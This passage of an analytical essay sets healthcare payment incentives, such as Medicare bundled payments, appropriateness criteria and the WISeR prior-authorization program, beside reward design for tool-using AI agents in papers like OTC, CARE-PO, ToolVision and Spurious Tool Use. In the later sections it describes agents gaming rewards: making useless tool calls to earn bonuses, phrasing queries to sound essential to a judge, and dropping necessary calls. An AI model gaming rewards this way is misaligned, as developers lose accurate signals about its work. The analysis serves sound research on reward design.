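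Results are weaker for medical conditions than for surgery. *Physician and Hospital Performance in Medicare's Updated Bundled-Payment Model for Joint Replacement* found savings of $855 per joint replacement for participating physician groups and $613 for participating hospitals, but describes the evidence on medical episodes as mixed. One likely reason is that surgeons can plan a knee replacement and the recovery after it, while a patient with sepsis arrives as an emergency, often with other illnesses, and the hospital may be able to safely cut less of the follow-up care.

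Medicare's newest mandatory program, CMS's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model* (TEAM), began in January 2026 and will last five years. It covers only joint replacement, hip fracture surgery, spinal fusion, heart bypass and major bowel surgery. It applies to about 741 hospitals in 188 markets, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Preparing for TEAM*. CMS sets a target price for everything from the operation to 30 days after discharge. The earlier program covered 90 days, so hospitals now have less reason to avoid costs that arise later in the recovery.

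*CMS’ Transforming Episode Accountability Model*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that hospitals face no losses in 2026 and that most will face them by 2027. First-year results may therefore understate the eventual effect, as they did for joint replacements.

### Too little care, costly patients and extra episodes

A provider with a fixed payment can also save money by withholding useful care. The risk is greater under capitation, where the payment doesn't depend on treating the patient. *The Impact of COVID-19 on the Performance of Primary Health Care* (Korneta, Kludacz-Alessandri and Walczak, 2021) covers four Polish clinics that received a monthly sum for each registered patient. Between March and November 2020, the clinics provided 5.8% fewer services than in the same months of 2019. When schools closed, the national health fund kept paying one clinic for its school nurses, and the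 clinic moved them to COVID testing, which it sold separately.

That clinic's margin more than doubled, but much of the increase came from higher payment rates and the sale of tests. The pandemic would have reduced visits under any payment method, but under fee-for-service the clinics would also have lost the income from those visits.

If the payment depends on the diagnosis, doctors can also exaggerate how ill a patient is. Reif and colleagues cite several studies that found this, with mixed evidence on whether the extra money improved care or enriched the doctor. In their own experiment, exaggeration could help a patient. A moderately ill patient needed four services, but the payment for an honest diagnosis covered only three, which lowered the chance of a good outcome from 95% to 65%. A doctor who reported a severe illness received enough for all four. Some participants instead provided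 too little care, which Reif and colleagues attribute partly to concern for the insurer's money.

Hospitals can also avoid patients who are likely to need expensive care, or perform more operations to collect more bundled payments. In the first year of the joint-replacement trial, neither the number nor the mix of patients changed measurably. Over the longer period, the share of patients who had originally qualified for Medicare through a disability fell by 0.6 percentage points more in the chosen areas. This may mean that hospitals avoided some costly patients, but the share of high-risk patients did not change. Extra admissions may be a greater danger where hospitals have more discretion over whom to admit, as in the Chinese hospitals where low-value admissions rose under payment per case.

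### The OTC reward

For AI agents, many later papers use a reward called OTC as their point of comparison. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, based it on the fewest calls that have produced a correct answer to the same question. If an attempt makes m calls and the fewest so far is n, the reward for a correct answer simplifies to

sin(πm ÷ (m + n))

A wrong answer gets no reward. If some attempt has succeeded without any calls, n is zero and the reward becomes cos(πm ÷ (2m + c)), where c is the maximum number of calls. The table gives the reward for a correct answer when the maximum is four.

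| Fewest calls that have worked | 0 calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Wang and colleagues multiplied this efficiency score by the score for correctness. When they added the two instead, training was unstable and the model could increase its reward by making fewer calls even if its answer was wrong.

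A weakness of the formula is that the fewest calls that ever worked may reflect a lucky guess. In the search example, the agent is right half the time without searching, so n soon falls to zero. The expected reward is then 0.50 for no searches, 0.80 × 0.87 = 0.69 for one and 0.90 × 0.71 = 0.64 for two. One search earns the highest reward, although two would be better at the true cost of 0.05 per search.

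Wang and colleagues compared OTC with Search-R1, an agent rewarded only for correct answers. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and an older one called PPO, which does not compare groups of attempts. The results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, are below, with the average number of calls in brackets.

| Model and algorithm | Answer reward only | OTC |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% (1.74) | 35.5% (1.01) |
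| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% (1.43) | 44.4% (1.01) |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9% (3.28) | 44.6% (1.04) |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% (1.70) | 44.4% (0.99) |

The 7B model trained with PPO made 68% fewer calls with almost no loss of accuracy, so most of its earlier searches were unnecessary. The 3B model trained with PPO lost nearly five percentage points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues also changed the instructions to tell the model to search only when necessary, which may explain part of the reduction in calls.

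OTC reportedly raised "tool productivity", the number of correct answers per call, by up to 215%. That measure can reward too little searching. For the 3B model trained with PPO, productivity rose by 51% while accuracy fell. In the search example, one search has a productivity of 0.80 and two have 0.45, so the measure favors stopping too soon.

The evidence from competition math is weaker. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, fell from 23.3% to 20.0% under OTC as its calls fell by half. The difference is one problem, though *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a penalty that depends on difficulty, describes it as a 14.2% drop. AdaTIR's own gain of 6.6 percentage points, with 44.4% fewer calls, is about two problems.

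### When a price ends tool use

*S1-VL*, the model that reasons about scientific images, can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image, up to eight times. Its original reward gave 0.5 for a correct answer, up to 0.3 for consistent reasoning and up to 0.2 for efficient tool use. The developers didn't intend to discourage the first tool call. Zero calls and one call both earned the full 0.2, and each further call reduced that amount.

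The first call could still indirectly lower an attempt's consistency score. For attempts that used the tool, half of that score depended on whether the last cropped image contained enough information to answer the question. Attempts without a crop avoided this check. The table assumes that the answer is correct and follows from the model's reasoning.

| Tool use | Original reward | Revised reward |
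|---|---|---|
| No calls | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, crop misses the evidence | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under the original reward, using the tool could lower the consistency score but never raise it above what an attempt without a crop could get. A crop was therefore worthwhile only if it made a correct answer more likely. Early in training, the model was more reliable without the tool, so it stopped using it.

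The revised reward ended the collapse. It splits the 0.2 equally between efficiency and a bonus for using a tool, and an attempt with no calls gets neither. Even a correct attempt with eight calls can therefore earn 0.90, more than the 0.80 for a correct answer with no calls.

To teach the model more selectively when to leave images alone, the developers removed unhelpful image operations from its worked examples before reinforcement learning, but kept the written reasoning. A version trained without this step made more unnecessary tool calls and scored 51.4% on a medical-image test, compared with 58.4% for the model trained with it.

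OTC can cause a similar collapse. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) used it to retrain three sizes of Qwen3.5. After 300 training steps, the largest, with 27 billion parameters, averaged only 0.01 calls per attempt. An earlier saved version already made too few calls on some questions. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts, it averaged 0.42 calls and got 45.6% right, compared with 72.0% for the version trained with Ye and colleagues' own method. The two smaller models did not collapse under OTC, so model size alone does not protect an agent.

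A price can be especially harmful before an agent has learned to use its tools. Suppose its early queries are so poor that the first search raises the chance of success only from 0.50 to 0.53. At a price of 0.05, the agent does better without searching, so it gets no practice at writing better queries. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models on correct answers alone before adding a price per call.

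### Call limits and free allowances

A developer can instead set a hard limit on the number of calls. In the search example, a limit of two would give the right number of searches without penalizing each one, but the agent could not properly research a question that needs five. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a small fixed limit can cut off valid attempts at complex problems, and that strong penalties can make training unstable.

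A limit also doesn't teach an agent when to stop. Before training, Ye and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model reached the limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of its attempts at GAIA, a set of long research tasks, and nearly all of those attempts failed. When the prompt stated a budget, the model's average number of calls rose slightly, from 8.3 to 8.5, and its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%.

An allowance of penalty-free calls, like the one in Abdelaziz and colleagues' lenient penalty, is less severe than a hard limit. But an agent can waste those calls, and the right allowance differs from task to task.

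### Budgets that vary with difficulty

A fixed medical payment has to be higher for patients who need more care, or providers will lose money on them. The Polish clinics received €4.29 a month for most adults aged 40 to 65 and €10.24 for people with chronic conditions. The joint-replacement program adjusted its targets less thoroughly, based mainly on the reason for admission and past spending. Kim, Meath and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes*, found that hospitals with many disadvantaged patients reduced spending as much as other hospitals, but needed larger cuts to earn a bonus and were less likely to get one.

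GRPO removes part of this problem by comparing attempts at the same question, and a single penalty per call lets the agent make more calls where they help more. But on a task that requires 25 calls, a penalty of 0.05 per call adds up to 1.25, which is more than the reward of 1 for success. The agent earns more reward by giving up, much as a hospital might avoid a patient whose care costs more than it will be paid.

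Ye and colleagues' CARE-PO prevents this by making calls cheaper on harder tasks. Before training, a language model reduces a successful attempt at each task to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the task's budget. An attempt's cost is

u = (calls + repeated calls) ÷ budget + share of the required evidence not found

A repeated call therefore counts twice. At the middle of three price levels, a correct answer earns

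1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − u)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5. An attempt that finds all the evidence and spends exactly its budget earns 1. One more call lowers the reward by 0.16 if the budget is three and by 0.05 if it is ten.

The lower price on long tasks makes sense if completing them is worth more. If every correct answer has the same value and every call the same cost, a uniform price would be better, and the agent should sometimes abandon a hard task.

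The term for missing evidence discourages guessing. A correct answer with no calls has u = 1, so it earns no more than a correct answer that used the whole budget. The term also removes much of the reward for answering from memory when the agent knows the answer. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for the evidence the agent found, but always less than a correct answer.

Users can ask the trained agent for low or high effort. During training, the penalty for each call is about 2.25 times as large at low effort as at high effort when usage is near the budget. The table gives success rates on GAIA, with the average number of calls in brackets. The OTC result for the 27B model comes from before its collapse.

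| Model | Before training | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
| 9B | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| 27B | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

Both methods removed many calls. Neither lowered success rates by more than half a point, and CARE-PO usually raised them. For the 9B model at low effort, more than half of the reduction in calls came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit. Calls also fell by 57.5% on questions that the model answered correctly in every run before and after training, so the rest of the reduction was not simply due to giving up sooner. But a language model classified 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

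Those losses are more visible on shorter tasks. Most questions in four other test sets require only two linked facts, which leaves fewer calls to remove safely. On one of these sets, the 9B model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. The 4B and 27B models had no statistically significant losses on any of the four.

CARE-PO also needs a successful attempt at every training task before it can set a budget, and a program that can check the final answer. Developers often have neither for open-ended research. The quality of the budget depends on the successful attempt used to set it, just as a hospital's target price depends on what similar patients cost in the past.

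## Can rules about when a step is appropriate prevent waste?

A fixed payment, or a penalty for each step, gives a clinician or an agent a reason to do less but doesn't show which steps to leave out. For example, agents trained with CARE-PO dropped many useless calls, but a language model classified about a fifth of the dropped calls as necessary. Appropriateness criteria are rules that specify the patients or situations for which a step is justified.

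In medicine, rules about when a step is appropriate have had small effects when doctors could ignore them and apparently larger ones when payment depended on approval. Two recent experiments with AI agents reduced needless tool use by tying rewards to whether a tool was necessary. The main difficulty in both fields is correctly judging whether a step is necessary.

### The RAND/UCLA method

Randomized trials are the best evidence on whether a treatment works, but they rarely cover every kind of patient that doctors see. In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a way to fill the gaps with expert judgment. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the steps:

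1. Researchers summarize the evidence on a procedure.
2. Together with clinicians, they sort possible patients into scenarios by symptoms, medical history and test results. Studies have used anywhere from about 200 scenarios to more than 3,000.
3. Each member of an expert panel, often nine people, rates every scenario from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse.
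4. The panel meets for a day or two to discuss the scenarios on which its members differed. Each member then rates every scenario again, and they don't have to agree.
5. Researchers classify each scenario by the median rating and the amount of disagreement.

One scenario for heart surgery describes a patient with two diseased arteries, a weakened heart, a very abnormal stress test, low to moderate surgical risk, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment.

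A procedure is classed as appropriate if its median rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel disagrees, the procedure is classed as uncertain whatever the median. A nine-member panel is usually considered to disagree when at least three members give ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three give ratings of 7 to 9. The ratings below are invented.

| Nine ratings, in order | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Verdict |
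|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Appropriate |
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 2 | 6 | Appropriate |
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | Uncertain |
| 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Uncertain |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | Inappropriate |

The second and third panels reach different verdicts because one expert's rating differs by a single point. An "uncertain" verdict can mean that the experts are split, as in the third panel, or that they mostly agree benefits and harms are about equal, as in the fourth. Penn Medicine's rating guide for imaging uses the same scale and labels some verdicts "with disagreement" to distinguish the two.

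The panel ignores cost, so it can rate a procedure appropriate even if the benefit is too small to justify the price. In the invented search example, the third search raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.92 and does no harm. A panel might well approve it, even though the gain of 0.02 is smaller than the cost of 0.05. The method also has a stricter category, "necessary," for appropriate procedures that a doctor would be wrong not to offer.

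### How reliable are the ratings?

The verdicts depend partly on who sits on the panel. In one test, researchers randomly assigned experts to three separate panels for each of two procedures. Agreement was good among the panels on treating narrowed heart arteries but less than adequate among those on hysterectomy, perhaps because the hysterectomy panels had fewer good trials to guide them.

Doctors who perform a procedure tend to give it the highest ratings for appropriateness, and primary care doctors tend to give it the lowest. Under fee-for-service, the doctors who perform it have a financial interest in generous criteria, though they may also sincerely trust it more. Fitch and colleagues recommend panels that mix specialties.

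Later trials have supported at least one expert panel's ratings. In 1984, when only one randomized trial of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery existed, the panel rated how appropriate the operation was in different scenarios. Over the next 14 years, six more trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios and contradicted none. Those scenarios covered only about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, so the trials had not tested the ratings for most operations.

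The early RAND studies also found that areas with more procedures did not have a higher share of inappropriate ones. A British study found both serious overuse and underuse of heart procedures, although British doctors performed only a seventh as many as American doctors. Cutting the number of procedures therefore doesn't ensure that the remaining ones go to the right patients. This is the strongest reason to want criteria as well as a fixed payment.

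### Advice that doctors can ignore

A busy doctor can't look through thousands of scenarios. RAND researchers once condensed 2,332 scenarios for hysterectomy into 102. Software can also search the scenarios for the doctor. With clinical decision support, a doctor who orders a scan enters the reason for it and sees a rating of how appropriate the scan is before confirming the order.

Medicare tested such rules for scans in a demonstration that began in 2011. Software checked orders against criteria for appropriate use, at first recording its ratings without showing them to clinicians and later showing them. Peter Hussey and colleagues at RAND analyzed 117,348 orders from 3,340 clinicians and found that the share of rated orders that were inappropriate fell from 11.1% to 6.4% after clinicians began to see the ratings. But the software could not rate about two-thirds of all orders because it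 found no relevant criteria for them.

Doctors also seldom revised an order after seeing a poor rating, changing 4.8% of the orders initially rated inappropriate and canceling 1.9%. These revisions were far too few to explain the fall from 11.1% to 6.4%, so most of it must have come from a change in what doctors first entered. They may have learned to order fewer inappropriate scans, or just which reasons earned a good rating.

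A randomized trial found a smaller effect. Joseph Doyle and colleagues assigned 3,511 providers at Aurora Health Care, a hospital and clinic network, to work with or without alerts about scans that were likely to be inappropriate. The alerts reduced orders for those scans by 6% but did not significantly change the total number of expensive scans.

The Choosing Wisely campaign relied on persuasion alone. From 2012, medical societies published lists of tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question. Alan Rosenberg and colleagues examined insurance claims for seven of the earliest recommendations. Scans for uncomplicated headaches fell from 14.9% of patients to 13.4%. One type of heart imaging also became slightly less common, but two of the discouraged services became more common. The lists had little visible effect on what doctors did, though the campaign may have influenced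 them in ways that claims don't capture.

With a 2014 law, Congress tried to make doctors consult approved criteria before ordering an MRI, CT or similar scan for a Medicare outpatient. Medicare would pay for the scan only if the claim recorded that they had done so. Doctors could still order a scan that the criteria rated as inappropriate, so payment depended on performing the check, whether or not it affected the decision.

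CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, repeatedly postponed the payment rule and withdrew the program's regulations effective January 2024. It had found no workable way to verify consultations accurately while processing claims. The program therefore never tested whether withholding payment would improve doctors' choices.

### When the insurer must approve first

Under prior authorization, a doctor asks the insurer to confirm before treatment that it will pay. Private insurers use it widely, but traditional Medicare long limited it to a few services.

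CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) reports an encouraging drop in Medicare's spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, after Medicare began to require prior authorization for them. Spending fell by almost a third, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. The pandemic came between those dates, so prior authorization may not explain the whole decline.

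The evidence on ambulances is more informative because it includes patient outcomes. When Medicare required approval for repeated, scheduled ambulance rides, an evaluation found no resulting increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. That suggests many of the rides were unnecessary, or that patients found another way to travel.

WISeR, a larger test, began on January 1, 2026, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. It covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors can request approval before treating a patient, or treat first and have a contractor review the claim before Medicare pays it. The contractors are technology companies, which CMS invited to use AI, but a human clinician must review every refusal.

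#### Paying contractors for refusals

CMS pays the contractors a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refusal starts from average past spending on the service in that region. It can be written as

payment = average spending × (1 − past refusal rate) × contractor's share × quality adjustment

Suppose the average spending is $2,000, Medicare used to refuse 3% of claims, the contractor's share is 10% (an invented figure), and its work meets every quality standard. The contractor then earns 2,000 × 0.97 × 0.10 = $194 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. This rewards the contractor for each refusal, although CMS attaches conditions to the reward.

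The most important condition is that the contractor loses the payment if it later approves the request or the doctor wins an appeal. It can collect only once for the same patient and service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and it must cover the cost of each new review. CMS also audits decisions and cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones.

These conditions make careless refusals less profitable but don't remove the incentive. A refusal with a 70% chance of reversal still earns $58 on average, so refusing pays better than approving unless further reviews and possible penalties cost the contractor more than that. A wrong refusal that nobody contests earns the full $194 unless an audit catches it. Contractors may earn more by refusing patients whose doctors have little time to appeal.

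The adjustment for past refusals is also too small if contractors refuse most of the claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 requests and refuses 100, including the 30 that Medicare would have refused. Only 70 of the refusals save money, but the contractor still gets credit for 97 after the 3% discount.

A contractor earns nothing when a doctor stops requesting an inappropriate procedure, so teaching doctors the criteria would reduce the contractor's income, although CMS can penalize contractors that provide too little education. Paying the same fee for a correct approval as for a correct refusal would avoid this conflict. Medicare comes closer to that with its ordinary claims contractors, which it pays for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

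#### The first year

The program started badly. Between January and March, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the contractor had agreed to decide within three. CMS also questioned one contractor's pattern of refusals. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had once received in about two.

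*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports widespread refusals and some accounts of harm to patients. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which published the article, sued CMS to obtain the records. Hanson notes that the warning letters do not establish whether any patient lost medically necessary care.

Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota found that Medicare's prior-authorization pilot immediately reduced use of the services it covered (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). They could not determine whether patients needed the care they did not receive (University of Minnesota, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*). A contractor that refused requests at random would also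 reduce use, so the drop is not evidence that the criteria worked.

Changes in spending will be hard to interpret too. Most of it goes to skin substitutes for wounds, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* attributes the growth in that spending largely to rising prices. CMS changed how it pays for these products nationwide on the day WISeR began, and expects that change alone to cut spending on them by nearly 90%.

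WISeR's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the program, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that kept WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

### Penalizing calls that a judge finds unnecessary

A developer can have a second language model review an agent's tool calls. *Spurious Tool Use* tested this on agents that had learned to use search for the wrong reason.

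The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 math problems, which benefit from running Python code. They rewarded only correct answers. In each version of the experiment, they added the same irrelevant text to every factual question but to none of the math problems. These cues included what looked like a reference number from a web index, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and an instruction about how to format the answer.

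After training, they added the cues to math problems. The table gives results on GSM8K, the grade-school math test.

| Cue | Search rate without cue | Search rate with cue | Search rate with cue, after training with penalty | Accuracy with cue, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index number | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% | 83.0%, 92.8% |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% | 86.4%, 92.0% |
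| Answer format | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 81.6%, 91.8% |

The web index number raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points, although searching the web doesn't help with grade-school math. During training, this cue had appeared only on questions where searching often helped, so the outcome reward gave the agent no reason to distinguish the cue from a real need to search.

The penalty nearly eliminated the effect. GPT-5 Nano judged whether each call was necessary to answer the question, and each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5 from the reward. Necessary calls added nothing, so the agent could not increase its reward by making more of them. Accuracy on the problems with cues rose in all three cases. It also rose on a harder math test, though with one cue it remained 3.8 points below that of an agent trained without cues.

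The experiment is artificial, because real training data would rarely contain an irrelevant phrase that matches the need for a tool so closely. The effect largely disappeared when 70% or fewer of the training questions with the cue were factual. Each result comes from a single run of 30 training steps. Similar cues for Python had little effect, which the researchers attribute partly to the agent's failure to learn to use Python well.

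A larger gap is that the paper reports the penalty's results only for math problems, where searching is never useful, so a judge that rejected every search would have done equally well. A harder test is whether the agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

#### How often can the judge be wrong?

With a penalty of 0.5, an agent gains from a useful call only if

chance of wrongful rejection < gain in success ÷ 0.5

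In the invented search example, the first search raises the chance of success by 0.30, so it remains worthwhile unless the judge rejects such searches more than 60% of the time. The second search raises it by 0.10, so a rejection rate above 20% discourages it. A large penalty therefore works well for tools that are either essential or useless, but the judge must be much more accurate when calls help a little.

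The judge's instructions themselves cause some wrongful rejections. They classify double-checking as unnecessary, even though a check can catch an error. They also set the standard at what a "competent model" could do without the tool. A small model may need Python for a calculation that a stronger one can do reliably without it, and the judge would penalize the small model for using it.

### Testing whether a tool helps

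*ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured whether tool calls were necessary for the particular model being trained. The model answers questions about images and can call tools that read text, find objects, count them or estimate depth.

Before reinforcement learning, they had the model attempt each question 16 times without tools. If it succeeded at most eight times, they gave it eight more attempts in which it could use tools or answer directly. They then set a bonus for each question:

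| Result of the test | Bonus for a correct answer with tools | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least two successes with a tool and at most one without, when tools were available | 0.5 | 8,460 |
| Exactly one success with a tool | 0.2 | 6,481 |
| 9 to 15 successes out of 16 without tools | 0 | 9,980 |

Questions that the model always answered correctly without tools were left out, as were hard ones on which tools showed no clear benefit. The reward also includes credit for the right format and a penalty of 0.05 for each tool call beyond the sixth, but that penalty applied to only 0.15% of attempts.

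Mao and colleagues compared their bonus with one of 0.2 for using tools successfully on any question. Theirs averaged about 0.22 over the training questions, so the two schemes offered almost the same amount and differed mainly in how they distributed it across questions.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Same bonus everywhere | Bonus where tools helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in large images) | 77.0% | 77.0% | **85.9%** |
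| ChartQA (charts) | 87.8% | 88.4% | **90.1%** |
| MME-RealWorld-CN (real-world scenes) | 54.4% | 50.6% | **68.7%** |
| FSC-147 (average counting error) | 15.8 | 12.2 | **11.6** |

The targeted bonus did better than a uniform one on all nine tests in the study. With the uniform bonus, the agent made more useless calls, such as redisplaying an unchanged image or rotating it for no reason. This is good evidence that it matters which calls a developer rewards.

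The study by Mao and colleagues is weaker evidence against rewarding outcomes alone. When they removed the tool bonus, the agent stopped using tools entirely, but they don't report that agent's scores on the nine tests. The agent that Kim and colleagues trained to answer questions about photos also stopped using its tool, and its accuracy on the main test rose.

#### What the test can miss

The ToolVision test can credit a tool that contributed nothing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly with or without tools, but calls a tool out of habit whenever one is available. Every correct answer in the second set of attempts then counts as a success with a tool. The question would qualify for the largest bonus about 58% of the time.

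Mao and colleagues expect a model that knows the answer to give it directly, because it has not yet been rewarded for calling tools. But in Zeng and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, models called tools almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones. Comparing success rates with and without tools would avoid this mistake.

Eight attempts are enough even for that comparison only when a tool makes a very large difference. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 0.80 and 0.90, as with the first and second searches in the example, a developer would need roughly 200 attempts of each kind.

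### Opinion or experiment?

| | Judge's opinion (*Spurious Tool Use*) | Comparison of attempts (ToolVision) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict applies to | Each call | Each question |
| Standard | What a competent model could do | What this model could do before training |
| Requires a known correct answer | No | Yes |
| Extra attempts per question | None | 16 or 24 |

The comparison is usually the better guide to whether tools help, because it is based on results rather than predictions. But it only measures whether tools helped on the question as a whole, so it can't distinguish a useful second search from a wasteful third. A judge can assess individual calls and can be used on open-ended tasks that have no answer key.

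Medicine relies more on opinion because a doctor can't treat the same patient twice, once with an operation and once without. Randomized trials compare groups of patients instead, and panels extend the results to patients the trials didn't cover. Similarly, a developer could compare attempts on a sample of questions, use the results to measure the judge's error rate, and then rely on the judge for other questions.

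### Criteria that go out of date

A panel's ratings reflect the evidence available when it met. Fitch and colleagues warn that a new technique can make an operation safe for patients previously too frail for it, and that new evidence can change a procedure's rating from appropriate to inappropriate.

Whether an agent needs a tool for a question can change during training. Mao and colleagues tested this need once and kept the bonuses fixed. If the agent later learns to answer one of the 8,460 questions directly, a correct answer still earns 0.5 more with a tool than without one, so the bonus rewards an unnecessary call. Repeating the test during training would correct this but would require many more attempts.

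A judge can also become outdated when developers train a stronger model. A stronger model may need less help with arithmetic or small print, but it still has to look up today's share price. Criteria for when to search may therefore last longer if they are based on whether the information could have changed since training than on how hard the question is.

### Learning to pass the review

The doctor who requests a step usually supplies the information used to judge whether it is appropriate. If the criteria allow a back scan only after six weeks of pain, a doctor who wants one sooner can report six weeks when the patient has had four. Under WISeR, doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. This helps when a form was incomplete, but it also lets a clinic learn which wording gets approved.

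Criteria can also be too rigid, since no list of scenarios covers every patient. Fitch and colleagues suggest letting doctors depart from the criteria if they explain why, and collecting the explanations for experts to review. That would allow unusual but sensible decisions, though stock excuses might soon become common.

An agent could learn the same habit. The judge in *Spurious Tool Use* sees the text of each call, so training might favor queries that sound essential over queries that find something. The judge's instructions reduce this risk by directing it to consider what the question requires, not whether the call looks reasonable.

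In ToolVision, the agent can earn the bonus with a tool call that adds nothing, without having to persuade anyone. On a question that carries the 0.5 bonus, it would only need to display the image again without an error and then answer correctly. The trained agent rarely did this, redisplaying an unchanged image on fewer than 2% of the questions in each test.

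## When is it right to reward the action itself?

An outcome reward can teach an agent to take a useful step only if the agent tries the step during training and the benefit shows up in the results. If either condition fails, rewarding the step itself may work better, even though it can encourage unneeded steps. Health systems make the same exception when they pay doctors for each vaccination despite concerns about excessive scanning.

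### Steps the agent never tries

Suppose that early in training a model searches in only 1% of its attempts, and one in five of those searches finds something useful. With a group of 16 attempts per question, 85% of groups contain no search, so training can't compare searching with answering from memory in those groups. Only about 3% contain a search that helped. A reward for correct answers might eventually favor searching, but the model could stop searching before then.

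*R1-Searcher* avoids this problem by rewarding searches before it rewards answers. In the first stage, which has 350 questions, an attempt earns 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for using the right format. A clumsy search earns as much as a good one, so training reinforces searching even while the model does it badly. The second stage, with about 8,100 questions, has no search bonus. When the researchers skipped the first stage, their Llama model stopped searching and answered every question directly.

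This bonus is less risky than one for every search, because a second search earns nothing extra.

Some models don't need the bonus. In *R1-Searcher++* (2025), the same team replaced it with 805 worked examples, and trained another version of their Qwen model without any warm-up. That version still averaged 1.96 searches per question on Bamboogle, compared with 1.74 for the full method. The exploration argument is therefore strongest for models that rarely use a tool their instructions offer.

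Tool use can also collapse after an agent has learned it. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent whose database calls fell from 3.0 to 1.0 per question within 50 training steps. *PyVision-RL* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes such collapses partly to weak incentives. Its agent analyzes images by writing Python code. A correct answer earns the agent a reward of 1, plus 0.1 for each tool call it made in that attempt. Both tool use and accuracy rose during training.

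Their formula is a risky way to prevent a collapse because it doesn't cap the bonus. A correct answer after ten calls earns 2.0, so an agent that makes ten calls and is right 60% of the time averages 1.2, more than it would earn by answering every question correctly without a tool. Zhao and colleagues point out that training can also penalize correct attempts for being concise. To limit this, they train on the groups with the most varied rewards, which tend to contain both right and wrong answers.

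The finished agent scored 88.7% on the V* image test, compared with 78.5% for the model it was built on. But it had also learned from 7,000 worked examples, each with at least two rounds of tool use, so the bonus may not explain the gain. A decline in tool use isn't always harmful, since the photo agent Kim and colleagues trained became more accurate as it stopped zooming in.

### Checks that matter once in 10,000 tasks

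An agent may try a check many times without ever seeing it help. Suppose an agent can confirm that a backup exists before it deletes files. Each check reduces its reward by 0.01, but in one task out of 10,000 the check prevents a loss of 500. That is an average of 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 per task, five times the reduction.

The table leaves out the reward for the task itself, which is the same either way. The last column assumes that half of the attempts in each group include the check.

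| Task | Reward with the check | Reward without it | Standardized advantage of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup exists (9,999 in 10,000) | −0.01 | 0 | −1 |
| Backup missing (1 in 10,000) | −0.01 | −500 | +1 |
| Average | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.9998 |

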